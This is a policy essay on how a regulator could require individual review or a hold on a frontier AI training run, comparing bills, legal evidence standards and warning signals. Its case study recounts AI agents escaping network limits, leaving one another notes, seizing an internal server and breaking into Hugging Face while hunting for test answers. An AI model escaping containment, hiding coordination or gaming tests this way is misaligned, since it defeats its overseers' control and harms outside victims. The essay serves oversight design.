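The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, comes closest to controlling training. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI require developers to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the obvious input. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models even before internal deployment and might well notice a worrying run early.

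The same draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes the emergency power as one to "stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. Whether this power could apply to a model still in training will depend on the final wording.

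Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. The legislation would let the government block risky training and would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would clearly apply to a run before deployment. But the proposal is still an outline, and the hard choices about definitions and procedure have not been made.

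| Proposal | When the government could act | Could it reach a run before deployment? | The example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After an incident outside testing | No | Outside: unreleased, and its computing costs 11.8 million dollars against a threshold of 100 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | On an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, with doubt about runs still below 10^26 operations | Outside, unless it builds on a much larger model |
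| MONITOR Act | Before release | No, on the published description | Not before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Through limits on development, testing before deployment and emergency orders | Yes, through limits on inputs | Depends on which models count as frontier models |
| Amodei's outline | When training is risky | Yes | Depends on where the law sets the line |

The Kill Switch bill's threshold of 100 million dollars is fairly close to the FRONTIER bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. At the example run's prices and speeds, 100 million dollars buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, and 10^26 operations cost about 139 million dollars. But if the price of computing halves, a developer can do twice as much training before the Kill Switch bill applies, unless the government updates the definition, as the bill requires every year.

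These thresholds suit bills that leave most training unregulated. In the example regime, every run either meets the class conditions or has a license, so a review notice needs no size threshold of its own.

### A run, a model or a developer

A notice that names only one run is the least intrusive, but a developer could evade it in an afternoon by stopping the run, copying the latest checkpoint (the saved state from which training can resume) and registering the continuation as a new run. A notice that names the developer would prevent this, but it would also halt the developer's unrelated work and so in effect disqualify it.

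It is better to target a training run and any models derived from it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order on a model automatically extends to any version made by changing the model's weights, for example by fine-tuning it or merging it with another model. The order also extends to later models trained in substantial part on the original model's outputs. Without that rule, a developer could train a new model on the restricted model's outputs and reproduce most of its capabilities.

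If the restricted model were already on sale, the part about outputs could affect thousands of outsiders who had trained small models on its answers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. That would cover a data center that kept a run going for the developer after seeing the order, but not a student who had never heard of it.

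A notice can also cover a whole model family in advance, as when the government told Nvidia that future chips as powerful as the A100 would need licenses. For training, this would mean covering all of a developer's runs of a given type, such as protein design. This makes sense when the concern is a method the developer uses repeatedly. But if the authority would be concerned about any company using that method, it should change the class instead of notifying developers one by one.

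### Which risks count

The grounds for acting under these laws range from very narrow to almost unlimited. The AI Kill Switch Act requires that an incident has already happened. The Corps can act on any factor of the public interest. The same ground in an AI law would let an official demand review of a run because it used too much electricity or because a senator disliked the company.

Narrow grounds for requiring individual review protect developers and keep the class authorization useful, but they may not cover new dangers. Ten years ago, few legislators would have thought to include, as a ground, a model that conceals its abilities from its developer.

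A reasonable compromise is to list the harms and leave open how a run might lead to them. The FRONTIER Act has a workable list: help that is not publicly available with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The test can then be whether the run may produce a model capable of such harm, whatever the developer intends. The clause should also include EPA's ground for changed circumstances, but only as a reason to reconsider one of those harms, because by itself it would cover almost any run that lasted long enough.

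A low bar for review makes sense only if the notice leads to a real examination. If refusal is the norm, the statute should require a finding that would justify a ban. A clause has to list the harms and state how confident the authority must be, but these are separate choices.

### Who signs, and who has to agree

Each of these laws gives the decision to an official of a different rank. A district engineer, well down the Corps's hierarchy, can suspend a nationwide permit for one project. Most of BIS's notice clauses name a Deputy Assistant Secretary. The FRONTIER Act gives its emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the President's cabinet.

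A technical official seems a better choice than a cabinet secretary to sign a review notice, which leaves the final decision open. The head of a technical office is better placed to judge a training run and has less to bargain over. A cabinet secretary is accountable to Congress and can get other departments to cooperate. But the Commerce Secretary also takes part in trade policy, and the ethane letters of 2025 suggest that a license requirement can be a tempting bargaining chip. A secretary may also be slow to sign anything that could embarrass the government, or quick to sign against a company with which the government is feuding. The secretary can still decide whether to refuse the license.

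Other agencies could have a veto, a right to advise or only a right to be informed. A veto guards against one department's mistakes, and an intelligence agency may know things about a customer that the AI regulator doesn't. But a veto would also let a single reluctant agency block every notice. The AI Kill Switch Act requires consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary must consult the department's own Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement.

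Consultation without a deadline can delay a notice long enough to act as a veto. During five days of consultation, the example run would perform another 1.4 × 10^24 operations, about a sixth of its total. A clause could give other agencies one working day to comment before the notice goes out, or let the regulator inform them afterward. The agencies' agreement matters more at the licensing stage, when there is more time and more is at stake.

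The regulator also needs to hear about worrying runs. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the licensed private verifiers that would assess the largest developers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. EPA's rule is more open because any interested person may petition. An AI law could also accept petitions from employees and outside researchers, while leaving the decision with the official who signs.

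### Making the class authorization lapse

A class authorization should state, as one of its conditions, that it does not cover a run after a notice takes effect. Otherwise, even if the authority has the power to send notices, a developer could argue that its existing permission is still valid and that the authority must properly revoke it before requiring a new one. The EU includes such a condition in its general export authorizations.

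The US Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies must act, defines "license" broadly enough to include many kinds of permission. Before an agency withdraws a license, it must usually give written notice of the facts and a chance to correct the problem, with exceptions for willful conduct and public safety. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security's export control work from these provisions. A new moratorium law would have no such exemption unless Congress wrote one.

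If the class authorization covers a run only until a notice takes effect, the authority can argue that the permission ended on its own terms and was not withdrawn. A court might still focus on what the developer has lost rather than on the wording. Congress would be wise to settle the matter by stating in the statute which procedure applies to a notice.

The provision must also specify when the permission ends. Ending it at the moment of notice gives the authority the most control. Keeping it in force until a licensing decision, as EPA's rule does, protects the developer but lets the run finish. The notice could also set the end date, so that an official who sees no immediate danger can give the developer a few days to apply. This flexibility is useful, but the permission should end immediately by default, because a notice sent in a hurry may leave out the date.

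A new clause must also fit with other statutes. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official could limit a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorize such limits only if it expressly referred to section 8 of the Act. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the moratorium law, a developer facing a review notice would surely argue that the authority had used the wrong statute. A sentence in the moratorium law that names section 8 and preserves the power to send notices would prevent this dispute.

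### Notices under an agreement between states

If several countries agree on a moratorium, someone must decide whether a training run in one of them needs individual review. The simplest arrangement is to let the national regulator decide. It knows the developer, can serve papers on it and can go to a local court. But it may also want its own country's companies to win. Other governments would see few notices and could not tell whether the runs were safe or the regulator was lenient.

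An agreement could instead let another party request a notice. The EU allows something like this for exports, though the country that receives the request can refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. For AI, a request could likewise take effect unless a large majority of the parties voted against it.

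The convention's record is discouraging, however, because no state requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. This is perhaps because an accusation does diplomatic damage, especially if it is mistaken. A request for review of a training run might be easier to make, since it accuses nobody of a breach. But it might be too easy, and a government whose companies had fallen behind could ask for a review of every leading run abroad.

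The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes furthest toward central control. Its inspectors would review every mid-sized run, so the treaty body would need a notice only where it had exempted a class of activity. The draft also provides for challenge inspections when one party suspects another. A central body can treat rival countries' developers alike and combine what different governments know. But it would have to be trusted with the details of the world's most valuable training runs, even by governments that are spying on each other's runs.

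A treaty binds states, so a letter from an international body to a company in California normally has no legal force unless American law gives it that force. In practice, the national regulator would have to send the notice, even if another body made the decision.

National regulators should probably send notices on their own initiative, and the treaty body should be able to require one when a party requests it. The regulator would have a day or two to send the notice or explain why it won't, and the body would decide any dispute. The requesting party would have to show its evidence to the body, but not necessarily to the developer's government. This requirement would filter out some requests meant only to slow a competitor, but it depends on states trusting the body with their intelligence, which they may not do at first.

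### A model clause

The following wording is an illustration for the example regime, written for a single country.

> 1. The Director of the AI Licensing Office may, by written notice to a developer, require an individual license for a registered training run if the Director has [the required evidence] that the run may produce a model capable of causing a listed harm. The Director may do this whatever the developer's intentions, and even if the developer has complied with the class authorization.
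> 2. The notice applies to the named run and to any other training by the developer, its affiliates or anyone acting with them that starts from the run's weights or relies substantially on its outputs.
> 3. The class authorization stops covering that training when the notice is served, or at a later time specified in the notice. Earlier training remains lawful, and a notice is not a finding of breach.
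> 4. The Director must inform the other responsible agencies within one working day but does not need their agreement.
> 5. Every class authorization must include paragraph 3 as a condition.

Suppose that on day 12 of the example run, after about 3.4 × 10^24 operations, a former employee tells the authority that the medical model is learning to design proteins and that its training data include measurements of protein toxicity. The developer registered the run honestly, and its purpose is medical. The authority can still act under paragraph 1 if the employee's account is good enough evidence, because that paragraph covers what the model may be able to do. It would struggle to act under a clause about intended use.

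Suppose the developer copies the day-12 checkpoint to a sister company and resumes training there. Paragraph 2 covers the sister company because it is an affiliate and starts from the same weights. If the developer instead stops training and registers a smaller model that learns from the checkpoint's answers, paragraph 2 also covers that run.

But the developer could also start again from scratch with the same code and data. The new run would use neither the old weights nor the old outputs, so the clause as written would not cover it. Starting over would lose 12 days and about 4.7 million dollars of computing, but the developer might accept that to avoid a long review. The drafter should add to paragraph 2 any run that is "substantially similar" to the named one. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same phrase to stop the Secretary from issuing repeated provisional orders on the same facts,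 and it would work as well against a developer that keeps restarting the same run.

The clause also does nothing about a notice that arrives after training has ended. By day 31 the run is over and the training was lawful. Paragraph 3 covers what the developer does next with the weights only if that counts as training, and selling access to the finished model does not. Unless another law controls release, a developer that learned of the authority's interest on day 29 would have a strong incentive to finish quickly.

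## What evidence should trigger a notice

The model clause lets the Director send a notice on "[the required evidence]", leaving the standard of evidence to be filled in. If the standard is too high, the authority can't examine a run until it can nearly prove that the run is dangerous, and by then it has little need of a review. But a developer could lose its class authorization over a rumor if the standard is too low. Existing law offers several possible phrases, and the choice among them depends on what officials can realistically know about a run that hasn't finished.

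### Legal standards from the weakest to the strongest

The table lists six standards, roughly from least to most demanding. The ranking is a judgment, because the standards come from separate bodies of law and nobody drafted them to be compared.

| Words of the standard | Source | What the authority can do once it meets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Items "are or may be intended" for a dangerous use | EU dual-use regulation, Articles 4(1) and 12(6)(c) | Require an authorization for those items |
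| "Unacceptable risk" of use or diversion | US export rules, section 744.22(b) | Require a license |
| "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" | EU AI Act, Article 90 | Alert the AI Office, which may then assess the model |
| "Reasonable suspicion" about an exporter's ability to comply | EU dual-use regulation, Article 12(7) | Bar the exporter from Union general authorizations |
| "Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" | US Entity List rule of 2008 | Require a license for exports to a named foreign party |
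| "Adequate evidence" | US nuclear rules, 10 CFR 2.202 | Keep an order in force while the recipient contests it |

The two export phrases at the top, from the European Union and the Bureau of Industry and Security, require so little evidence that a single unconfirmed tip could satisfy either.

Article 90 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is the only one of the six that concerns AI models. It lets a panel of scientists send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the alert to describe the relevant facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission has recruited 60 experts for the panel, and its *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a majority of members to support an alert, or 31 votes if the panel is full. An alert does not restrict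 the model, so a fairly low bar seems right. The requirement for written reasons is worth copying, but collecting 31 votes could take up a large part of a 30-day training run.

The Entity List standard requires facts that an official can name. The stated purpose of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Authorization To Impose License Requirements for Exports or Reexports* (2008) is to let the government review exports to risky foreign parties before they happen. Some commenters wanted BIS to limit one of the grounds for listing to imminent and serious violations. BIS declined and noted that an "imminent" violation is part of the test for a temporary denial order, which cuts off a party's export privileges. Export law therefore already sets a lower bar for requiring review than for stopping trade.

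The phrase "specific and articulable facts" comes from *Terry v. Ohio*, the 1968 U.S. Supreme Court case on when a police officer may stop and frisk someone. Courts use it to explain what makes a suspicion reasonable. "Reasonable cause to believe" sounds stricter than suspicion, but these two rows of the table may differ little in practice.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and radioactive materials, can put an order into effect before the recipient has a hearing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders* lets the recipient object that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The recipient must offer evidence for this objection, but the NRC's staff must then persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports both the order and the need for immediate effect.

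The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) quotes a definition of adequate evidence as "reliable, probative, and substantial (but not preponderant)". Preponderant evidence makes something more likely than not, so the staff can meet the standard with less. The definition comes from a 2005 case in which the commission's licensing board upheld the immediate suspension of Safety Light's two licenses because adequate evidence showed that the company had willfully failed to make monthly payments into a cleanup fund.

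Missed payments are easy to document, but an AI regulator would have to predict the danger of a half-trained model, which would take far more work under the same standard. The standard would still be usable, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may also act on "potentially hazardous conditions" when nobody has broken a rule.

### Evidence before a treaty body: North Korea in 1993

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreement, it may seek a special inspection if its information, including the country's own explanations, is "not adequate" for it to fulfill its responsibilities, even if it does not suspect a weapon.

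In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The agency's inspectors took samples to check. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when somebody separated the plutonium. The samples pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991. The United States also gave the agency satellite photographs of two sites that looked like undeclared stores of nuclear waste.

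In February 1993, Director General Hans Blix asked to inspect both sites. When North Korea refused, the agency showed the photographs to its board of governors, which backed the request. In March, North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board referred the case to the UN Security Council in April, but the special inspection never took place.

Photographs from one interested government might not have persuaded the board by themselves, but the agency's own measurements independently contradicted the declaration. A treaty body for AI would want the same combination, such as one member's intelligence about a data center and chip logs that don't match the registered run. Like the agency, it would still need the state to let inspectors in, even after its board accepted the evidence.

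### Three findings that could justify a notice

The run may not match what the developer registered. A model registered as "medical" may be a general chatbot, or the run may use more chips than the register shows. The authority only has to compare the declaration with the facts, not decide how dangerous the model is. Strictly speaking, such a run was never in the class and already needs an individual license. The notice is still useful because it settles the developer's legal position from then on, even if the mistake was honest.

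A training run may also match what the developer registered but be more dangerous than the class assumed. This is the main reason to have the power to require individual review, but it is also the hardest finding to support because it requires a forecast. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the model reaching the "Critical" level of its safety framework. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help.

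Although "cannot rule out" is a weak statement about probability, it came from the company that knew the model best, and the concern turned out to be right. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the released model was OpenAI's first to reach the Critical level. An authority that required a firm finding would have had to wait for the later tests.

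A class can also become outdated even if no particular developer gets surprising results. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can reliably complete on their own. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute thought this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow about 2.8 times at the older rate and about 5.9 times at the newer one. If the old assumption no longer holds for any run in the class, though, the remedy is a new class rather than a notice.

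The remaining possible finding is that the developer cannot contain the model. This finding concerns safeguards around the run, such as network controls and monitoring, and the developer may be able to fix the problem in days. The authority should have facts about the named run, because a general complaint about a company's poor security is closer to a ground for disqualifying the company.

### What OpenAI could have known before July

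In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test of hacking ability and were looking for the answers. OpenAI later published a technical report with a dated account of the events, which makes this the best public case for examining when the evidence would have been strong enough to trigger a notice.

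| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8–13 | AI agents in training runs try to get around network limits and start leaving one another notes on an internal software server |
| May 26 | Agents use a flaw in that server to reach the internet; around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
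| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of the server, and take it offline |
| July 7–8 | Hacking tests resume; the next day agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 19–20 | A new alarm leads OpenAI to connect its own models with the break-in |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training of the main model involved |

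By May 26, agents had escaped their network limits and someone at the company had seen it. These specific facts would arguably have met the Entity List standard for a finding of failed containment, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. By July 5, the evidence was reliable and substantial enough to meet the NRC's standard too, but only six days remained before the attack.

These dates make the low bar look somewhat better than it is. OpenAI admits only "with the benefit of hindsight" that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and nobody has published how many similar alarms led to nothing. An outside authority also would not have known any of this in May unless the company or an employee had reported it.

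The first public accounts were incomplete as well. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and did not mention the warnings in May and June. A week later it explained that the second model was an internal prototype that it had never meant to release. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, Hugging Face's own account had not named the software server that the agents exploited. An authority that acted on July 21 could easily have sent its notice about the wrong run. Astra was the obvious pre-release model, and OpenAI says that Astra was not involved. (A different internal model from the Astra family did take over the same kind of server on July 19, so the suspicion would not have been absurd.)

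OpenAI also acted without a notice. It paused some frontier training for two weeks and restarted one large run only on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. An authority might reasonably hold off if a developer has already stopped and shares its evidence, but OpenAI reached that point after the harm had occurred.

### What tests on a checkpoint can show

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both Astra models solved the test in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The institute had expected the test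 to hold "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

These were finished models, but an authority could run the same kind of test on a checkpoint. A result like this would be strong evidence that a run had become more dangerous than expected for its class, but weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the reasons: the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

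The missing safeguards matter less for a decision about training. The authority wants to know what the weights can do, and a thief or a clever user may get past the safeguards later. The absent defenders and the setup error are real weaknesses, because they could make an ordinary model look alarming. (GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the test was still far from easy.)

An all-or-nothing test can exaggerate a change. The security company Irregular gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra a range of separate hacking challenges. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rises from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, and neither model solved an "elite" one. That is a large improvement but not a leap from never to always. An attack on a whole network is a long chain of steps, so a moderate gain at each step can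 turn constant failure into constant success. (It is odd that the older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests treating the labels with caution.)

Small samples are another problem. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* compares two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an easier simulated network. The earlier one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. If the two were equally able and the nine successes fell randomly among the 20 attempts, the later checkpoint would lead by at least this margin about 18 percent of the time. The improvement is more convincing because the later checkpoint also solved a second simulation, of an industrial control system, that no earlier model had solved.

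Behavior depends on the setup even more than ability does. Gooding cites figures from the UK institute showing that GPT-6 Astra did something its testers had not approved in 60 of 499 samples, or 12 percent. When the instructions explicitly forbade internet access, the number fell to 2 in 500. OpenAI describes another of the institute's tests, in which the agents had live internet access but no explicit rules for using it. The institute thinks this may have contributed to an incident. After July, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

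The 0.4 percent and 12 percent figures describe the same model in different setups. A developer will tend to quote the lower figure, while an anxious official will tend to quote the higher one. The authority should determine which setup more closely resembles the conditions of the run. In training, that is often the setup with fewer instructions.

Tests can also understate the danger. Models early in training often follow instructions poorly, so a checkpoint may fail a test even though it has learned the relevant chemistry. A test can also miss a capability if it is too short. On the easier network, the AI Security Institute let models process up to 100 million tokens (chunks of text) per attempt, and a hurried regulator might stop long before that. A test that finds a dangerous capability on day 12 is therefore more informative than one that finds none.

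### Records, reports and tips

| Evidence | What it can show | How early | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and power records | Size and timing of a run | From the first day | They do not reveal the purpose or the data |
| Tests on checkpoints | What the model can do so far | Once there is a usable checkpoint | Results depend on the setup, and early ones may be too low |
| Incident reports | Harmful or unintended behavior | After the first incident | Careful developers find and report more |
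| Security breaches | Failed controls or stolen weights | On discovery, sometimes weeks late | The flaw may be in a supplier's product |
| Whistleblowers | Data, plans and ignored warnings | At any time, even before the run | They may have a partial view or a grudge |
| Rivals' tips | Technical flaws that others can check | Mostly after release | Rivals profit from a delay |
| Intelligence | Hidden customers, theft and foreign plans | Sometimes before the run | Several reports may come from one source |

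Compute records are good for exposing a run that uses twice the declared number of chips, but they are less reliable near the ceiling. Suppose better software lets each chip in the example run sustain 5 × 10^14 operations per second instead of 4 × 10^14. The total becomes 8,192 × 5 × 10^14 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the limit. The number of chips, the running time and the rental bill stay the same, and electricity use might rise only modestly. The authority would need the run's own logs to detect the excess.

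Power records can also raise false alarms. A data center that draws more electricity than expected may be using it to train a larger model or to answer customers' questions.

Incident reports depend on the developer's willingness to look for incidents. A company with good monitoring will report more of them than a careless one, so a simple count would make the more careful company look worse. If every report led to a notice, developers would also have a reason to monitor less. Mandatory reporting would help a little. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* notes that the AI Kill Switch Act would require reports and the preservation of forensic records, and that Representative Moran introduced a separate incident-reporting bill in June.

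The victim of a breach may know about it before the developer does, but not know whose model is responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described more than 17,000 recorded events and correctly blamed an autonomous AI agent system, but the company could not tell which model had powered it. An authority with that disclosure on July 16 would have known that some developer had lost control of a model, or that a criminal was using one, but not which developer to notify. The agents had also used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, so the breach alone did not prove that OpenAI had been unusually careless.

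Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps. A member of the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' activity in May could have alerted an authority weeks before any outsider saw signs of it. Employees are also the most likely source of information about training data, which power meters can't measure. But an engineer's account may be outdated or incomplete, because the engineer may have left before the developer removed the data or may not know about a safeguard that another team built. The best accounts name a file, a date or a meeting that officials can check.

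Rivals have the skill to find technical flaws and an obvious reason to exaggerate them. If the authority can reproduce a rival's finding, it can largely ignore the motive. It should also run the same test on other models, as Anthropic did with the jailbreak of Fable 5. A tip that nobody can reproduce, such as a general claim that a new model is frightening, deserves very little weight.

Intelligence may be the only way to learn that a medical company's main customer is a front for a weapons program, but it can be badly wrong. American claims before the 2003 invasion of Iraq about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made the story up. Officials who see the same claim in several reports should check whether those reports all rely on the same source.

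### What one signal is worth

Even a good signal can produce mostly false alarms if the problem it detects is rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose developers register 200 runs a year under the class authorization, and one in 100 is actually outside the class. Suppose also that a signal, such as an unexplained jump in a data center's power use, appears in 60 percent of the runs outside the class and 3 percent of the rest.

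- Runs outside the class: 200 × 0.01 = 2, of which 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 show the signal
- All other runs: 198, of which 198 × 0.03 = 5.94 show the signal
- Chance that a run with the signal is outside the class: 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 5.94) ≈ 0.17

The signal raises the probability that a run is bad from 1 percent to about 17 percent. But an authority that sent a notice every time the signal appeared would send about seven a year, and only about one would be right. It would also miss an average of 0.8 of the two bad runs because they never show the signal.

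Suppose a second signal also appears, such as an employee's report, which is five times as likely in bad runs as in good ones. The two signals are easiest to combine as odds. After the power signal, the odds that the run is outside the class are 1.2 to 5.94, or about 1 to 5. Multiplying by five gives about 1 to 1, a probability of 50 percent.

If the authority waits for both signals, it would send fewer wrong notices but also catch fewer bad runs. If the second signal appears in half of the bad runs and a tenth of the good ones, the authority would send about 1.2 notices a year, and half would be right. Wrong notices would fall from about six a year to 0.6, and the number of bad runs caught would fall from 1.2 to 0.6.

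The multiplication works only if the signals are independent. If the employee learned about the power use from the same newspaper article as the authority, the report adds almost nothing and the probability stays near 17 percent. The starting rate matters just as much. The power signal would raise the probability to about 2 percent if one run in 1,000 were outside the class, and to about 51 percent if one in 20 were. Nobody knows the true rate because the regime doesn't exist yet. Once it does, examining a few randomly chosen runs each year would be a cheap way to estimate the rate.

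### When a notice is worth sending

Let *p* be the probability that the run is outside its class, *L* the average loss that a review would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of the review to the authority and the developer together. If the authority does nothing, it accepts an expected loss of *p* × *L*. If it sends a notice, it incurs *C* whether or not the suspicion is correct. A notice is therefore worth sending when

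*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If a review costs 500,000 dollars, a notice sent after the power signal alone pays for itself when *L* is above roughly 3 million dollars. After both signals, *L* only needs to be 1 million dollars.

*L* is an average over all the runs outside the class, most of which would probably do no harm. If review would prevent a billion-dollar disaster in one such run out of 100 and nothing in the others, *L* is 10 million dollars. The bar is then 500,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 5 percent, and a 17 percent suspicion is well above it.

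If *L* is large enough, the rule seems to justify reviewing every run. At the starting rate of 1 percent, any *L* above 50 million dollars makes a review worthwhile even for a run with no warning signs. This is a fair objection to the class authorization but not to the notice, because a regulator that believes *L* is that large should not have authorized the class. By authorizing it, the regulator implicitly judged that *L* is lower (or that it can't review 200 runs a year), and it should use the same judgment when it decides on notices.

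The rule omits some harms that are hard to quantify. Wrong notices make the class authorization less valuable to everyone, and a leaked notice can damage a company that did nothing wrong. *L* is also smaller if the review is poor, because a review that would miss the danger prevents no loss. The calculation is more useful for comparing cases than for deciding a close one.

The authority can often improve its estimate of *p* with little effort before it decides. For example, it could ask the developer for a day's logs, which might explain the power use or provide the second signal. It should skip this step when the developer could use the warning to hide evidence or move the run.

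### A low bar for review and a higher bar for a hold

Under the same rule, a hold should require more evidence than a review. A hold is worthwhile only when the probability times the additional loss avoided by stopping now exceeds the cost of stopping. For the example run, ten idle days cost up to 3.9 million dollars. At that cost, the probability would have to exceed about 39 percent even if the hold avoided the full 10 million dollar loss. In this example, one signal is enough to justify a review, but a hold requires two.

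Another reason to require only limited evidence for a notice is that most of the decisive evidence is inside the developer's systems, and the authority gets to see it through the review. Requiring strong evidence first would restrict reviews to cases where someone had already leaked it. The usual reason for demanding proof is also weaker here because a notice is not an accusation.

Critics can reply that a notice still burdens the six developers out of seven who are innocent, even though nobody has accused them. Each has to answer questions, pay lawyers and explain the notice to investors. A low bar for evidence also gives officials with other motives an easy excuse to send a notice, as the ethane letters suggest. And unless the Director sets a later date for the class authorization to lapse, evidence that is enough to trigger a review is in effect enough to stop the run.

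The higher standard of evidence for a hold also carries a risk. While an authority waits for adequate evidence of danger, the run continues, and the model may do damage or a thief may copy the weights. For example, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7 with new protections that seemed to have fixed the problem, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

Two standards of evidence still seem better than one, provided that the higher standard depends on what could happen during the review and not on whether disaster is likely overall. The Entity List wording is the best of the six for a notice, and the NRC's standard suits a hold. The Entity List wording requires facts that the Director can write down and a court can later check, but it doesn't require the danger to be probable. "May be intended" and "unacceptable risk" are too loose for a power that can be used even against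 a developer who follows the rules.

With these choices, the evidence part of the model clause could read as follows. The wording is again an illustration.

> The Director may send a notice if specific and articulable facts give reasonable cause to believe that the run differs materially from its registration, that it may produce a model capable of causing a listed harm, or that the developer may be unable to contain the model. The Director may order a hold only on adequate evidence that serious harm could occur, or become much harder to prevent, before the review ends. If the evidence does not meet the standard for a hold, the notice must allow the run to continue for a stated period.

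In the example run, the Director has enough evidence for a notice if the former employee who comes forward on day 12 can name the toxicity dataset and explain how she knows about it. A hold would need more evidence, such as the dataset itself or a test showing that the day-12 checkpoint can already design a working toxin.

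## Issuing the notice and deciding what happens to the run

Suppose the former employee in the example run calls the AI Licensing Office at 8 a.m. on day 12 and gives enough detail to justify a notice but not a hold. Officials still have to check her account, write an order engineers can follow, and decide how much of the training may continue, while the cluster performs 1.2 × 10^22 operations every hour.

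### The steps in order

This timetable is an illustration for the example regime. It uses clock hours because a training run continues through nights and weekends.

| Step | Who does it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the information | Duty officer | 2 hours |
| 2. Test it against innocent explanations | An analyst who did not take the report | 12 hours |
| 3. Ask the developer, unless a warning would defeat the purpose | Case officer | 12 hours |
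| 4. Consult other agencies | Case officer | The same 12 hours as step 3 |
| 5. Decide on the notice and, separately, on any hold | Director | 6 hours |
| 6. Serve the notice | Case officer | 2 hours |
| 7. Confirm receipt | Case officer and the developer's emergency contact | 2 hours |

The whole sequence takes at most 36 hours, or 5 percent of the example run. A developer can move faster because its own teams already have the logs, which an outside office has to request. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

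The duty officer should write down what the source saw, such as "the training data include this file," before anyone draws a conclusion from it, such as "the company is building a toxin designer." The entry also needs a time stamp that nobody can change.

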